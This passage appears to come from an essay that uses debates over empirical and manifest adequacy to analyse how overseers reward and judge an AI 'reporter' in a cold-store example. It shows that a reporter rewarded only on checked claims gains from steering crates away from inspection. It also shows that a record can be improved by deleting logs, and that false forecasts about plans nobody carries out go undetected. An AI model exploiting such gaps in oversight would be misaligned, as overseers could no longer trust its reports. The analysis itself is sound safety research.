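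The objection also depends on the reward for an unchecked claim. Suppose the reward is 1 for a confirmed claim, −1 for a refuted one and 0 for an unchecked one. The reporter's expected reward is then 1 − 2w if it leaves the crate for the inspector and 0 if it sends the crate away. It gains from an inspection as long as its answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so it would send away a crate only if, after answering, it had come to think its answer was probably wrong.

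### Guiding practice and judging results

Hricko also defends manifest adequacy as a standard that can guide what scientists do. The argument uses the philosopher Hasok Chang's idea of an operational ideal, a goal that people may never reach but can approach by changing what they do, such as a virus test with no false negatives. Manifest adequacy is also an operational ideal, because scientists know how to fit a theory to the data they have and how to test its predictions about what they will see next. Empirical adequacy requires a theory to fit unobserved facts as well, such as those about the Antarctic bacteria that nobody counted, and in Hricko's view scientists can do nothing to bring a theory closer to meeting that extra requirement.

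Hricko nevertheless accepts Rosen's objection to making manifest adequacy the primary aim of science. Hricko's solution is to give science several aims, none of them primary. Scientists try to build manifestly adequate theories, but also to make new observations and produce new phenomena. The archaeologist digs because new observations are worth having for their own sake, then revises the theory if it does not fit them.

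The claim that nothing can bring us closer to fitting unobserved facts relies on a doubt about induction, which Hricko shares with van Fraassen and Chang. The claim seems too strong for the cold store. If the reporter were wrong about 24 or more of its 1,000 shipments, a random sample of 120 would miss every error less than 5% of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence about the other 880 shipments, including those nobody will ever look into, because any of them could have been in the sample. Overseers who reward the reporter on such samples help make it right about the rest. They cannot do this for a room that no inspector can ever enter, or for the Antarctic bacteria, and Hricko's argument looks right in those cases.

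Even in those cases, the argument is about guidance. Training needs guidance because a reward has to come from a check that somebody carries out. Judging a reporter doesn't require such a check, since we can say what would make a report mistaken even when we can't find out whether it was.

This difference matters when somebody can control what people observe. Of the 700 shipments in the earlier breakdown that nobody looks into, 400 had their temperatures saved in an unopened file, and 40 of those got warm. If the reporter called all 400 cold, then by the standard of manifest adequacy it has 40 errors if the company opens the file and none if the company deletes it unread. By the standard of empirical adequacy, it has 40 errors either way. A company that judged its reporter by manifest adequacy could therefore improve the reporter's record by deleting logs.

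Asay and Bordner's positive argument for manifest adequacy runs into the same difficulty. They suggest that a practice should aim for something its ideal practitioners could achieve. A community of scientists who recorded all their observations without error would be certain to end up with a manifestly adequate theory, but could never know that it was empirically adequate. Gava points out that this community would succeed just as well if it made half as many observations. Gava also imagines a second Earth whose people think men too dim for science and ignore what men observe. Its scientists could fulfil their aim with a theory that was wrong about much of what the men had observed.

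So there is a good case for using both standards. Only facts that somebody checks can set the reward, but people can still hold a reporter answerable for unchecked facts when they judge whether its reports were right.

Hricko's separate aim of making new observations is harder to turn into a reward. The company could give the reporter a bonus for leaving crates for the inspector. In the example with the fixed answer, the bonus would have to be at least 8.33w to make up for the risk, which is 0.83 for a crate with a 10% chance of having got warm and 4.17 for one with a 50% chance. The crates that the overseers most need to see therefore require the largest bonuses, and it is easier to let somebody else choose the crates.

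### Plans that nobody carries out

Empirical adequacy may be too weak a standard for some of the questions overseers ask. It covers only what actually happens, but people choosing between plans also want to know what would happen under the plans they reject.

Suppose the company asks whether it could save money by switching off the cooling for two hours each night. The reporter answers that the fish would warm to 8°C, when in fact they would have stayed below 5°C. Because of this answer, the company never switches the cooling off, so the fish never have an actual temperature that conflicts with it. The answer is therefore empirically adequate even though it is false.

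The system that guards the diamond raises the same problem on a larger scale. If it forecasts the results of 1,000 action sequences and carries out one of them, the other 999 forecasts describe videos that no camera will ever record. Its choice is still only as good as those forecasts. If it wrongly rejects a safer plan, later events may never reveal the mistake.

The philosopher Quentin Ruyant defends a stronger standard as part of modal empiricism, where "modal" refers to what is possible or necessary. In this view, nature contains real possibilities and real limits on them, and a theory is empirically adequate if it correctly delimits the range of possible experiences. *Modal Empirical Adequacy* (2021) starts with single cases, in which a model applied to a particular system is accurate if it permits what the system actually does. A general model has to do more than succeed in every application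 that anyone makes. Ideally, it should also be right about the phenomena "when we are not looking".

One argument for the stronger standard is a revised form of Rosen's objection, which Hricko traces to Ruyant and to Ladyman and Ross. Suppose a theory has passed every test so far and predicts that a certain experiment would create a phenomenon that would not otherwise exist. The theory may fail if scientists run the experiment, but if they don't, the phenomenon never exists and the theory does not have to fit it. A constructive empiricist therefore seems to have a reason not to run the experiment, even though creating new phenomena is a large part of experimenters' work. The stronger standard removes that reason, because a modally adequate theory has to be right about the result whether or not anyone runs the experiment.

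Hricko answers the objection by treating the production of new phenomena as an aim in its own right, without appealing to unrealised possibilities. For the cold store, this would be a reason to try switching off the cooling on a few nights. But if nobody ever tried, it would not make the reporter's answer wrong, even though the company would still have lost money by believing it.

The modal standard requires facts about what would have happened, and Ladyman thinks van Fraassen cannot accept such facts without the metaphysics he wants to avoid. Monton and van Fraassen's example of the letter in the drawer only partly answers this objection. The insulation, the outside temperature and the weight of the fish are all actual facts, and together with known generalisations about heat they imply an answer. But that answer depends much more on the generalisations than the answer about the letter does,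 because the letter was already in the drawer, whereas no fish has been through a night without cooling.

The full modal standard also requires far more than overseers need, because the reporter must be right about every possible way to run a cold store. It would be enough for the reporter to be right about the plans that someone is seriously considering, provided that the question specifies what else to keep fixed.

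### Widening what people can observe

Dellsén's main argument is that constructive empiricism has a problem much like the archaeologist's. The problem arises when a change in our epistemic community changes what counts as observable. Dellsén calls it epistemic immigration when the community admits new members with sharper senses, and epistemic upgrading when existing members improve their powers of observation.

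Suppose scientists could admit to their community beings who see electromagnetic fields as easily as we see light. A theory that was right about everything observable before these beings arrived might be wrong about the fields. If science aims only at empirical adequacy, which means being right about what is observable, scientists have a reason to keep them out. Actual scientists show no sign of such caution, and realists have no reason for it, because what is true does not depend on who can see it.

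Dellsén considers the defence that changing what is observable creates a new game, so we cannot compare success before and after the change. If chess players agreed to count stalemate as checkmate, they would arguably be playing a new game. But a player with a tournament next month would still prepare for whatever rules will apply then. Similarly, scientists would have a reason to prevent a change that made their theories fail. Dellsén is not certain that the objection succeeds, but sees no easy answer to it.

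According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen replies in part that science can have aims besides empirical adequacy, such as theories of wider scope. Those aims could give scientists a reason to extend their powers of observation. Dellsén, who had anticipated this kind of reply, objects that only a realist can explain why the extra aim belongs among the aims of science, namely that it helps us find the truth.

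Van Fraassen also denies that new members pose much of a threat. If their reports fit the theory, there is no problem. If their reports conflict with the theory and the original members can reproduce them with instruments, the theory was already inadequate. The original members need not believe conflicting reports that no instrument can reproduce.

In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, which takes its main title from Dellsén's paper, Gava (2024) replies that nobody can ever know that a theory is empirically adequate, and that we are extremely unlikely to have such a theory. If the remote chance of having one were a reason to avoid new observations in order to protect it, a realist who might already have a true theory should likewise regard further tests as a waste of public money. Gava adds that an instrument's output is itself observable. Anyone can see the image a microscope produces of a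 hornet's wing, and an empirically adequate theory already has to fit that image. If the image conflicts with a theory, the theory was inadequate before anyone used the microscope.

Gava's point about remote possibilities does not apply to the cold store. A report about one crate is narrow enough to have a good chance of being right, so a reporter with a perfect record has something to lose when the company buys more thermometers. Gava's point about instruments does apply. The crates' temperature was observable before the company bought the thermometers, so the thermometers can reveal the reporter's mistakes without adding to them. A company that judges its reporter by empirical adequacy has no reason to avoid buying them.

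A gas too faint for anyone to smell is a harder case. By van Fraassen's standard, a false report about the gas is empirically adequate today, but it would no longer be if people developed a keener sense of smell. Dellsén tentatively suggests defining empirical adequacy by what is observable to the community at any time, past, present or future. The verdict would then stay fixed, but it would depend on how human senses develop, which nobody at the cold store can know. A company that cares about the gas would do better to ask whether the report is true. For crates, the company does not have to choose between the two standards because, as Gava notes about the urns, truth and empirical adequacy amount to the same thing when a claim concerns only observable things.
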